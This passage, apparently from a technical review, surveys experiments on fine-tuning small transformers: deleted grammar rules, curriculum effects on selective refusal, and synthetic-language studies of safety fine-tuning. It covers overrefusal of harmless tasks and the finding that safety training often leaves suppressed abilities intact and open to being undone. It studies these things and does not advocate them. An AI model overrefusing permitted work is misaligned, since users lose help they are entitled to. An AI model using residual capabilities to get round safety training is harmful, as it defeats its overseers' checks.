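Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers on a grammar, deleted half of its rules, and fine-tuned the networks on text from the remaining half. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they let fine-tuning change every weight, and they continued it for up to ten times as many steps as pretraining. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules to generate text, but for a long time afterwards they could still use text containing those rules to predict what came next.

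### The Random Hierarchy Model

The grammar is a Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Every hidden symbol turns into $s$ symbols of the level below, and the tree has $L$ levels of hidden symbols. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols, and each hidden symbol has $m$ equally likely rules. The rules are chosen at random once, at the start, with the restriction that no two symbols can produce the same sequence. Unlike in the toy grammar, "a b" can't come from both A and B, so every string has exactly one tree. The $m$ sequences that a symbol can produce are its synonyms.

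The main experiment uses $s=2$, $L=4$, $v=24$ and $m=6$, so each string has 16 tokens and 15 hidden symbols above them. With 24 choices for the root symbol and six rules for each hidden symbol, there are $24 \times 6^{15}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$, possible strings. Pretraining covered at most 128 million of them, about one in 88,000. Keeping three of the six rules for each symbol leaves one in every $2^{15}$ (32,768) of the possible strings.

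An RHM is simple enough for a mathematical theory of learning. A learner can find the hidden symbols level by level, as Parley and colleagues describe, but group synonyms by their correlations with another token instead of with the top symbol. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) calculates how much text this takes when the task is to predict the last token.

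The difficulty is that a limited sample gives only a noisy estimate of each correlation. Count levels upwards from the tokens, so that level 1 is just above them. If two tokens have their nearest common ancestor at level $\ell$, their correlation has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{v^3 m^{2\ell-1}}$. With $P$ training strings, the noise is about $1/\sqrt{v^2 P}$. The correlation therefore emerges from the noise when

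$$P \approx v\,m^{2\ell-1}.$$

This is also the number of choices that determine the two tokens, with $v$ for the ancestor, $m$ for its rule, and $m^2$ for each further level down. In the experiments, the transformers' loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted amounts of data.

Learning can be faster if the network uses the groups it has already found. A token is closer in the tree to a hidden symbol than to the tokens below that symbol, so its correlation with the hidden symbol is stronger. Learning level $\ell$ then takes only about $v\,m^{\ell+1}$ strings. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, found this scaling in diffusion models, which generate strings by gradually removing noise. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, convolutional networks, which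 apply the same weights at every position, also followed this faster law, while transformers followed the slower one.

The transformers that Luo and colleagues trained followed the faster law. The two laws differ by a factor of 36 for the root in the main experiment. The earlier transformers predicted only the last token and had no feed-forward layers, whereas the later ones predicted every token and had them. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

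Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved part of this theory in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn to classify RHM strings from roughly $m^L$ examples. But networks don't learn all grammars level by level. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers on four-token strings from grammars with two levels of rules. The networks learned one level at a time when many rules per symbol had appreciable probability, but learned both levels at once when a few rules per symbol had nearly all the probability.

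The RHM is also easier than the cfg3 grammars in one important respect. Parley and colleagues point out that its tree always has the same shape, so a network doesn't have to work out where phrases begin and end. The deletion experiment therefore tests how deleting rules affects a network's knowledge of hidden symbols, but not how it affects parsing.

### What survives the deletion

Every string in the fine-tuning data was already possible in pretraining, and every hidden symbol still occurs, but each symbol now has three synonyms instead of six. For example, if a symbol X could turn into "p q" or "r t" and the deletion removes "r t", a network could stop writing "r t" but still recognise it as a form of X, or it could lose both abilities. Luo and colleagues took three measurements to distinguish these outcomes.

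They first let the network generate strings freely and parsed them with the original grammar to measure the share of hidden symbols at each level that used a deleted rule. This share began near one half, as expected with half of the rules deleted, and fell to nearly zero. Deleted rules just above the tokens disappeared first, and those at the root disappeared last. Some early strings were ungrammatical, but these soon became rare, so the network had switched to the kept rules rather than stopped following the grammar.

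To compare internal states, the researchers took a string made with kept rules and replaced one rule with a deleted synonym, which left the hidden symbol unchanged. They measured the similarity between the two versions in the activations from which the network predicts the last token. A similarity of 1 means that the network represents both versions identically. For comparison, they also replaced the hidden symbol itself with a different one. After the deleted rules had vanished from the output, the similarity between synonyms stayed close to 1 until orders of magnitude more steps had passed, then began to fall towards the level for different symbols. This decline began at about the same time for all three levels tested, whereas the network had learned the levels at different times in pretraining.

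A linear probe gave the same result. The researchers trained it to identify a hidden symbol using only strings generated with kept rules, then tested it on strings where a deleted rule had expanded that symbol. The probe could succeed only if the network still represented the deleted rule the same way as its kept synonyms.

The last measurement tests whether the network can use deleted rules when they appear in the context. In the test strings, the four hidden symbols above the last token follow kept rules, while the other eleven follow deleted ones. To predict the last token well, the network has to work out the hidden symbols from a kind of text it no longer produces. Its loss stayed close to the best possible value for a long time and rose only when the similarity between synonyms began to fall. On strings made entirely with deleted rules, the loss rose almost immediately, because the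 network also had to predict continuations that fine-tuning had suppressed.

After its behaviour has changed but before its representations have, the network resembles Jain and colleagues' counting networks, where a wrapper hid an intact mechanism. But here, unusual prompts did not bring the old behaviour back. Given the first half of a string from the original grammar, in which about half of the rules were deleted ones, the network still completed the second half almost entirely with kept rules. The intact representations may explain this. If "r t" produces nearly the same activation as "p q", the later layers receive little information showing that the text comes from the old grammar.

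When retrained on the full grammar in a test with one random seed, networks that had suppressed the deleted rules but still represented them relearned levels 2 to 4 much faster than a new network learned them. Level 1 took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even when the representations were intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also took longer after longer fine-tuning, even while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. The speed of relearning therefore does not prove whether a representation survived.

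### How long suppression takes

The theory of suppression starts from how much the deletion changes the correct prediction. Consider two tokens that come from the same level-1 symbol. Given the first token, the original grammar allows about $m$ second tokens, each with probability $1/m$. After the deletion, about $m_{\text{keep}}$ remain, each with probability $1/m_{\text{keep}}$. The squared changes in probability add up to

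$$m_{\text{keep}}\left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}}-\frac{1}{m}\right)^2 + (m-m_{\text{keep}})\frac{1}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}}-\frac{1}{m}.$$

With six rules cut to three, the sum is 1/6. At higher levels, the effect on the next token passes through more rule choices, and each choice dilutes it. There are about $m^\ell$ paths from a level-$\ell$ context to the token before the deletion and $m_{\text{keep}}^\ell$ afterwards. Averaged over the vocabulary, the typical change is

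$$\delta_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell}}-\frac{1}{m^{\ell}}\right)},$$

which shrinks roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{-\ell/2}$. In a linear model with fixed features, this change sets the size of the first gradient step. If the time to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to that signal, it should grow as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$. The measured curves for all four levels lined up when Luo and colleagues rescaled time in this way, and they did so for grammars with six, eight and ten rules per symbol.

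The table compares the two scaling laws for the main experiment. Times in each column are relative to level 1. In pretraining, level 1 does not follow $m^{\ell+1}$ and needs only a number of strings proportional to $vm$, because the network has no lower hidden symbols to infer.

| Level | Learning the rules in pretraining | Suppressing them in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.7 |
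| 3 | 216 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 5.2 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to reuse. In pretraining, the network has to learn the hidden symbols before it can learn the rules that connect them. In fine-tuning, it already has the symbols and only has to change how often it uses each rule. This is plausible, and the stable representations support it, but establishing reuse requires intervening on the representations as well as finding a scaling law.

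The derivation is also weaker than the close fit suggests, as the researchers acknowledge. It treats the network as a linear readout of fixed features, which is justified only at level 1. At higher levels, the correct prediction depends on combinations of hidden symbols, and the loss has already changed by the time these levels begin to adapt. When the researchers fine-tuned a linearised version of the pretrained transformer, level 1 changed on the same schedule as in the real network, but the higher levels changed more slowly. The real network must therefore adapt its features somewhat, even while synonyms keep the same representation. Why the simple law works for all four levels is an open problem.

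### Why the representations eventually decay

After the network stops using the deleted rules, it gradually loses its representations of them, although nothing in the fine-tuning data obviously favours this. Luo and colleagues propose that the loss comes from randomness in training. Each training step uses a random batch of strings, so the weights keep moving slightly even when there is nothing left to learn. These small movements add up and damage representations that the fine-tuning data no longer maintain.

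The hypothesis predicts how each change should depend on the learning rate $\eta$. The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight travels a distance of $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction is random, most of the steps cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. After 100 steps, a steady push has moved the weight by $100\eta$ and random noise by about $10\eta$. The time to cover a given distance $d$ is therefore

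$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast. The researchers tested this with rates of $3\times10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. Multiplying time by the learning rate made the suppression curves coincide, and multiplying it by the square of the rate made the representation curves coincide. Late in fine-tuning, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew as the square root of time.

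This argument is in some tension with the derivation of suppression times. If Adam made every step equally large, a weaker signal at a higher level should not matter much. A calculation by Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta for a simple linear model suggests how to reconcile the two. When a gradient is mostly noise, Adam moves a weight by about $\eta\mu\sqrt{B}/\sigma$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the gradient's mean, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $B$ the batch size. A stronger signal then speeds up learning, and learning time is still inversely proportional to the learning rate. This would explain the fine-tuning results only if the noise were similar at all four levels.

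Continued suppression might also cause the decay. The usual loss keeps pushing the network to make the deleted rules even less likely, which might eventually damage their representations. Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the network's top prediction. The share of deleted rules in the output then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, which rules out continued suppression as the cause.

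Two further experiments directly changed how the weights moved. The first pulled the weights slightly towards their pretrained values at every step. The network still suppressed the deleted rules on the same schedule, but the weights stopped drifting, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. The second used weight decay to pull the weights towards zero, and strong decay made the representations disappear sooner. These experiments are the best evidence that movement away from the pretrained weights causes the representations to disappear. They also show that suppressing the rules requires only a small movement, so a network can permanently change its behaviour and keep the old representations.

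A forecast must therefore take into account the learning rate as well as the number of fine-tuning steps. If one run uses three times the learning rate of another for a third as many steps, both suppress the deleted rules equally, but the run with the higher rate is three times as far towards losing its representations of those rules.

Experiments on natural language support part of this account. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, as it was for suppression in the RHM. Lower rates also caused less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Random drift over $1/\eta$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, so if noise were the only cause, forgetting should have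 kept shrinking towards zero. Some of it must therefore come from learning Spanish itself. They measured forgetting by the loss on English text, which rises even if a model has only stopped expecting English, so the results can't separate suppression from lost representations.

Fine-tuning settings can greatly affect how well a model keeps its earlier abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. They changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning rate.

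*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on forgetting per step that depends on the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. The bound allows the most forgetting at the start of fine-tuning, when the loss is high, but the RHM networks lost their representations long after the loss had stopped falling quickly. The two results are compatible because the bound applies to the loss on old tasks, which suppression can raise even while the representations remain intact.

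### New rules instead of fewer

Deleting rules is an especially mild form of fine-tuning because the network has already learned every rule that remains. Luo and colleagues also replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones and left the other levels unchanged. One might expect the network to relearn only that level and reuse the others.

At first, the network performed only as well as a predictor that uses just the levels below the change. With new rules at the root, it could still predict from the lower three levels, but with new rules at level 1, it did little better than chance. It then improved one level at a time, and took longest when the change was near the tokens, even though most of the grammar had not changed. The old rules for the higher levels were still correct, but the network could not apply them until it had learned to recognise the symbols they connect.

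The measurements used the new grammar, so we can't tell from them whether the old representations survived unused. But they show that predicting reuse requires knowing where in the hierarchy the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data, because a pretrained mechanism that is still correct may be useless for a while if its inputs have changed.

### English, French and program code

To test whether the same separation occurs in natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone, as a stand-in for deleting rules. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French.

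They tested the model's representations of French by comparing its activations for each sentence with those for the same words in random order. When the two become alike, the model no longer distinguishes a meaningful sentence from a jumble. The activations began to converge only after about 100 steps. Around the same point, the model also began to lose the ability to use French context to predict an English sentence. Fine-tuning on French alone gave the corresponding results for English, and the pattern also held for English and Turkish.

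Retraining the model on both languages supports this interpretation. After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as a model pretrained only on English, which is a better control than a new network.

The order of events is the same as in the grammar, but here the slower change began after only a thousandth as many steps as pretraining, so an ordinary fine-tuning run could easily reach it. These experiments used one learning rate for fine-tuning, so they don't test whether accumulated noise was the cause.

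The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder on Python files rewritten in a uniform style. Each run standardised either the indentation, to four spaces, or the way of inserting values into text. The researchers then measured whether the models stopped producing the other styles before they lost the ability to interpret them, and found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

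## The order of pretraining data and how selectively refusal can be trained

Luo and colleagues drew all their pretraining strings from one unchanging grammar. Developers of language models often change the mix of data during pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes affect the mechanisms a network forms. They pretrained small transformers on the same two tasks in different proportions over time, then fine-tuned them to refuse one task. Networks that had learned one task before the other used more separate components for the two tasks, and fine-tuning caused fewer refusals on the task they were still supposed to perform.

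The idea comes partly from research on people. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a 2022 review, describes evidence that people who learn two tasks in separate blocks represent them in separate neural subspaces. Artificial networks trained in blocks tend to forget the first task instead, so Bruijns and colleagues never removed either task completely.

### Two copying tasks

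Each training sequence contains four worked examples and a question. An example is a string of five symbols, a colon and an answer, which is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task. After "kqzbn:k", "fhdsi:f", "owrxc:o" and "vutpl:v", the correct answer to "jaegm:" is j. If the four answers had been n, i, c and l, the correct answer would be m. Only the examples show which task it is, and they almost always do so unambiguously, so the ideal predictor is practically the same whatever the proportions of the two tasks.

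The networks had two layers and trained for 120 passes through 20,000 sequences. On the balanced schedule, half the sequences were copy-first throughout. On the imbalanced schedule, 90% were copy-last for the first 10 passes. This share fell steadily to 50% over the next 80 passes and stayed there for the last 30.

All 100 networks on the imbalanced schedule reached at least 90% accuracy on both tasks with unseen sequences, but only 22 of 100 on the balanced schedule did. The other 78 soon reached about 50%, which a network can achieve by randomly naming either the first or the last symbol, and improved little after that. Their training loss kept falling, which Bruijns and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. Memorisation can't be the main obstacle, though, because when the researchers generated new sequences for every pass, none of 20 balanced networks learned both tasks, compared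 with 19 of 20 imbalanced ones.

The schedules differ in overall proportions as well as order, since about two thirds of the imbalanced networks' training sequences were copy-last. To separate the two factors, Bruijns and colleagues also trained networks on constant mixtures of 15% and 85%. All five runs with each mixture generalised, though more slowly, and refusal later spilled over less than after balanced training. The mixture therefore doesn't have to change over time to reduce this spillover. In both these runs and the imbalanced schedule, one task is much more frequent at first, so the network learns it earlier. Balanced networks that succeeded learned both tasks at about the same time. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the order in which the network learns the tasks, which uneven proportions can produce without any ordering of the data.

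### Refusing one task

For fine-tuning, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the answers to one task with a special refusal token. That task made up 90% of the fine-tuning sequences, and the other 10% came from the second task with its usual answers. They trained the networks for three passes through 20,000 new sequences, at one thirtieth of the pretraining learning rate. They then measured how often the networks refused the second task. This error corresponds to overrefusal in chatbots, which sometimes reject harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

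Networks from both schedules learned to refuse the intended task. The imbalanced networks rarely refused the other task at any stage and continued to answer it correctly. The balanced networks often refused it early in fine-tuning, then recovered. These results were the same whichever task the networks were trained to refuse. Since the unintended refusals were temporary, the pretraining schedule mainly affected how much damage a short fine-tuning run would do.

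We should expect a temporary rise when nine tenths of the fine-tuning answers are refusals, because a network that refuses everything is already right 90% of the time. It can then learn the exception from the remaining tenth. Palit and colleagues' networks similarly began by shifting all their answers towards the new people's attributes.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give a formula for this kind of interference. For a harmless prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the correct answer. One training step on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

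$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}})\cdot \bar g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar g$ is the average gradient for refusing the harmful prompts. The other two gradients are those for refusing and for answering the harmless prompt. If learning to refuse harmful prompts changes the weights in much the same way as learning to refuse the harmless one would, $m$ rises. Chen, Hao and colleagues measured such an imbalance in the chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its activations for harmful prompts and for wrongly refused ones were visibly different at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. In the copying networks, one would expect more interference of this kind when both tasks depend on the same weights.

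*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers another explanation of overrefusal, in which safety training teaches a model to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in harmful prompts. This could help explain why refusal spreads from one task to the other at all in the copying experiment, where both tasks use the same random strings. It can't explain the difference between the schedules, because both used the same kind of fine-tuning data.

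### Shared and separate circuits

To find out how the networks handled the tasks, Bruijns and colleagues compared the imbalanced networks with the balanced ones that had learned both tasks. They ablated the second layer's attention block by replacing its output with its average. They also used activation patching, in which they changed the answers in each sequence's four examples to fit the other task, then restored one activation from the original run and checked whether the original answer returned. The table gives accuracy after ablation and the share of lost accuracy that each restored activation recovered, in percent.

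| Second-layer intervention | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attention | 51.9 | 42.9 | 2.06 | 99.1 |
| Recovery from attention keys | 99.8 | 99.3 | 81.2 | 39.0 |
| Recovery from attention values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| Recovery from MLP input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 89.3 |

In the balanced networks, restoring the keys, which help determine where attention goes, was enough for both tasks. These networks apparently use the examples to decide which symbol to read, and a single attention block does this for both tasks. Without that block, their accuracies on the two tasks added up to about 95%, so they were probably still naming the first or last symbol but could no longer tell which one the task required.

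In the imbalanced networks, copy-first depended more on the attention keys and copy-last more on the MLP. Removing second-layer attention left copy-last intact but reduced copy-first accuracy to 2.06%. With 50 possible symbols, the first and last symbols of a random string match 2% of the time, so the damaged networks were almost certainly copying the last symbol of every string. The networks had learned copy-last, the more common task early in training, as a default and needed second-layer attention to override it, rather than learning a separate circuit for each task. This makes the 99.1% less surprising, because a network that always copies the last symbol will do well on copy-last even if it can't recognise the task.

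The two routes also overlap. Restoring the keys and values together recovered both tasks completely in both groups, so second-layer attention can support copy-last even though copy-last doesn't require it. Recovery varied widely among the imbalanced networks, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points for the figures in the table.

Linear probes could identify the current task well from the later layers of the imbalanced networks but not from those of the balanced networks, even though both groups could do both tasks. If a balanced network attends to the right symbol and copies it, the task does not have to appear as a separate signal at the position where the network answers. Before fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between activations for the two tasks was close to 0 in the imbalanced networks and close to 1 in the balanced networks, meaning that the balanced networks' activations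 pointed in almost the same direction for both tasks.

To locate the refusal mechanism in the fine-tuned networks, Bruijns and colleagues then copied activations from a sequence the network had learned to refuse into a matching sequence from the other task, and checked whether the network now refused that sequence. In the balanced networks, the attention keys triggered refusal and the MLP had no effect. In the imbalanced networks, the keys, values and MLP all contributed. Refusal therefore relied on components that had served the original tasks, which is good evidence of reuse. But in the imbalanced networks, refusing a task did not depend only on the component most important for that task, so the separation was still only partial after fine-tuning.

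The comparison has a selection problem, because only 22 of the 100 balanced networks could do both tasks well enough to include. Whatever allowed these networks to succeed may also have influenced their circuits. (An appendix gives 30 runs per schedule instead of 100, so some analyses may use fewer networks.) A wider set of runs with different training settings provides some reassurance. The few balanced networks in this set that developed specialised components also refused the wrong task less. Across all the two-layer runs, the correlation between specialisation and peak overrefusal was −0.70. In four-layer networks it was only −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation in overrefusal, compared with 49% in two-layer networks. Adding even one or two layers may therefore make this measure much less useful for forecasting.

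### Rule-breaking text early or late

In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues matched the total amount of each kind of text and used generated profiles similar to the bioS biographies. Each profile is one sentence that mentions five of nine features, such as name, home city, language, pet and usual drink. Each feature has four possible values.

Five rules with different priorities link the features. For example, people named Alice must be builders, and people with a pet crane must be doctors. The crane rule takes priority, so an Alice with a crane must be a doctor. The corpus contains 400 profiles that break a rule, 400 that follow at least one, and 400 that no rule applies to.

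On the balanced schedule, 40% of the training text broke a rule throughout pretraining. On the imbalanced schedule, the share rose from 5% to 80% but still averaged 40%. Bruijns and colleagues trained 20 four-layer transformers on each schedule for 800 epochs, then fine-tuned them for 200 epochs on text without violations.

They tested the networks in two ways. First, each network wrote 500 profiles from scratch. During pretraining, the share of profiles that broke a rule followed the share in the training text. After fine-tuning, it was close to zero for both schedules. The second test used 250 prompts, such as "This person is named Alice and works as a", that each triggered one rule and stopped just before the word the rule determines. At the end of pretraining, networks from both schedules gave similar probabilities to rule-breaking answers. After fine-tuning, the networks from the imbalanced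 schedule gave these answers a significantly lower probability than the other networks did.

Free generation may have hidden the difference because it lets a network stay close to familiar profiles. The researchers had kept the test prompts out of the training data, so answering them required the network to apply a rule in a new context.

Further schedules provide the clearest evidence that order matters. When the share of rule-breaking text fell from 80% to 5% instead of rising, the total amount was the same, but the networks followed the rules better at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then improved them less, however, and they ended up about as bad as networks trained on 80% rule-breaking text throughout. Networks on the rising schedule ended up about as good as those trained on 5% throughout. The text that came first therefore had an effect that neither later pretraining nor fine-tuning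 removed.

To explain this effect, Bruijns and colleagues examined how information about the condition, such as the name "Alice", reached the position where the network had to name the job. In the first layer, attention from that position to the name was stronger after imbalanced pretraining. Removing just this connection increased rule-breaking answers in both groups, but more in the imbalanced one, and left the grammar intact. The researchers also copied the first layer's attention output from a prompt that triggered a rule into one that did not. This made the answer required by the rule more likely, again more so in the imbalanced networks.

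First-layer attention weights also settled earlier in pretraining than those of later layers, so text from the start of training may influence them most. On the imbalanced schedule, this text mostly followed the rules. The stronger attention to the name appeared during pretraining, which suggests that fine-tuning reused it. Still, the experiment does not show that concentrating rule-following in the first layer caused the better result. Bruijns and colleagues report that the advantage held across settings that included one-layer networks, where all attention is in the first layer on either schedule. Concentration there is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

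*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect of order in people. Its 207 participants learned to classify eight pictures of bugs, six of which followed a simple rule while two were exceptions. Everyone saw each bug equally often overall. When the exceptions became more common over time, 65.3% of participants had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test, compared with 44.4% when the mixture stayed constant and 19.4% when the exceptions became rarer. Small networks trained on the same sequences showed the same ranking, at 51.4%, 41.3% and 29.2%. Participants who saw the exceptions mostly at the start may have forgotten them, so this experiment doesn't show that the earliest examples always matter most.

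### The schedule as part of the data-generating process

In the copying experiment, networks with the same ideal predictor and the same final mixture of tasks formed different mechanisms. In the profile experiment, equal amounts of rule-breaking text led to different results after fine-tuning. Knowing the contents of a corpus and their frequencies, but not their order, may therefore not be enough to predict which mechanism a network will form or what fine-tuning will reuse. Li and colleagues had already shown, in object-tracking networks, that the order of examples could determine which of two algorithms a network learned.

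Anyone who writes the data-generating process can include the schedule in it, but the results with constant mixtures show that a forecast also requires knowing the order in which the network will learn the tasks. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this order is predictable. It tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of existing models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and tasks that combined several skills usually came after the skills themselves. The order was not consistent when it was based on when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

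Tasks with similar internal representations also tended to have similar learning curves. This fits the idea that tasks learned together share components, but similar tasks might share components regardless of when they are learned. The copying experiment is better evidence because it changed the schedule and kept the tasks the same.

If a model's training schedule is unknown, its activations may reveal part of it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages. The model's average activations for test material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. It is not yet known whether the same method can recover the order of pretraining data.

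### Order effects in natural-language models

Bruijns and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models, which must learn many tasks at once. Experiments on natural language show that the timing of data matters, but the most effective time varies.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained 135-million-parameter models on general text, then on music text and finally on chemistry text. They moved part of the music text into general pretraining without changing its total amount. This made the models worse at predicting music text right after the music stage, but better at it after the chemistry stage.

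Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features of the data before weak ones. If pretraining contains no music text, features specific to music stay at zero, and in this idealised network later training can't activate them. The music stage then changes features that chemistry also uses, and the chemistry stage overwrites those changes. Some music text in pretraining lets the network form separate features that the chemistry stage doesn't change. Task-specific components may protect the copying networks from overrefusal in a similar way, although real networks can form new features after pretraining.

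In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material, such as harmful web pages rewritten with warnings and examples of refusals, at the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Introducing it earlier made safe and unsafe text easier to separate with a linear probe and slightly reduced overrefusal, as the copying experiment would suggest. But under ordinary sampling, the models that resisted harmful requests best were often those that first received the material after 20% or 60% of training. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, although more material did not consistently make the models safer.

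*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, varying only which came first. They then gave the models identical instruction and preference training. Preference training for general helpfulness made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the drop was smaller when the safety text had come last. On three tests, the refusal rate fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 percentage points with the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points with it first.

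This comparison shows an advantage for the final 1% of pretraining over the 1% before it. It doesn't test text from the beginning, because the OLMo-2 model had already trained on about 49 billion tokens before the first of the two blocks. The result therefore may not conflict with the profile experiment, where the earliest text had the lasting effect. The two experiments also measured different things, since Bruijns and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning removed unwanted behaviour, while Lu and colleagues tested how well refusal survived training for something else.

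In the main comparison, where models received a single final block of either safety or web text, the safety model also refused more harmless requests, so the protection was not selective either. The protection weakened as the block became smaller relative to earlier training. When the 500-million-token block was about 1% of the preceding data, the safety model's refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points less than the web model's. At 0.1% the difference was 3.0 points, and at 0.0125%, after four trillion tokens of pretraining, it was about 0.5.

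## Imitations of safety training and of harmful fine-tuning in synthetic languages

Bruijns and colleagues trained networks to refuse one of two tasks, regardless of the text. Safety training for chatbots has to be more selective, because the harm in a request usually depends on both the task and its object. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues built this dependence into an artificial language in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) and examined what safety training changed inside the network. In 2026, a second group used artificial languages to study how a few examples of bad behaviour can undo safety training far beyond those examples.

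### Safe and unsafe inputs in a grammar

Each input began with two task tokens, which specified what to do, followed by 15 to 25 text tokens from a PCFG, which stood for the object of the request. Each task token stood for a one-to-one substitution of symbols. If one turns p into q and the other turns q into r, the two together turn every p in the text into an r. The training data came from four grammars, and the same task token meant a different substitution in each, so the network had to identify the grammar from the text. The networks had six layers and about three million parameters. Over 100,000 steps, training moved gradually from predicting text to carrying out the instructions.

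To define safety, Jain and colleagues divided the nonterminals at the third level of one grammar into a "safe-dominant" and an "unsafe-dominant" set. Of the ten task tokens used in safety training, two were always safe, two were always unsafe, and six were safe only with text generated from a safe-dominant nonterminal. The network had to output only a special null token for an unsafe input and carry out the instruction as before for a safe one.

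Representing the nonterminals helps the network during pretraining, but sorting them into safe and unsafe does not. This suggests that safety training will reuse the network's information about the nonterminals and add the sorting.

### What the training changed

The researchers compared three methods. Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the network only on the preferred answers. Unlearning also pushes it away from the other answer, by minimising

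$$\ell(y^{p}) - \gamma\,\ell(y^{l}),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y^p$ the preferred answer, $y^l$ the other one and $\gamma$ a small weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs, but measures both changes relative to the original network. The table gives accuracy in percent for the higher of two learning rates, with the lower rate in brackets in the last column.

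| Method | Safe inputs: instruction followed | Unsafe inputs: null token | Unsafe inputs: instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 (72.8) |
| DPO | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 (40.7) |
| Unlearning | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 (31.2) |

The last two columns must come from separate measurements, since they add up to more than 100% for supervised training. All three methods taught the network to refuse almost perfectly, but they differed greatly in how much of the old ability remained accessible on unsafe inputs. As in the counting experiment, a lower learning rate left more of the old ability accessible.

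To find the cause, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, focusing on the first matrix $W$ of the MLP in the last two layers. They called the difference $\Delta W$. A small example shows the pattern they found. Suppose $W$ turns the input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, x_2, 0)$, leaving the third output unused. Safety training adds a $\Delta W$ that turns the same input into $(0, 0, 5x_2)$. If $x_2$ is near zero for safe inputs and large for unsafe ones, the third output stays near zero for safe inputs and becomes large for unsafe ones. The first two outputs stay the same in both cases.

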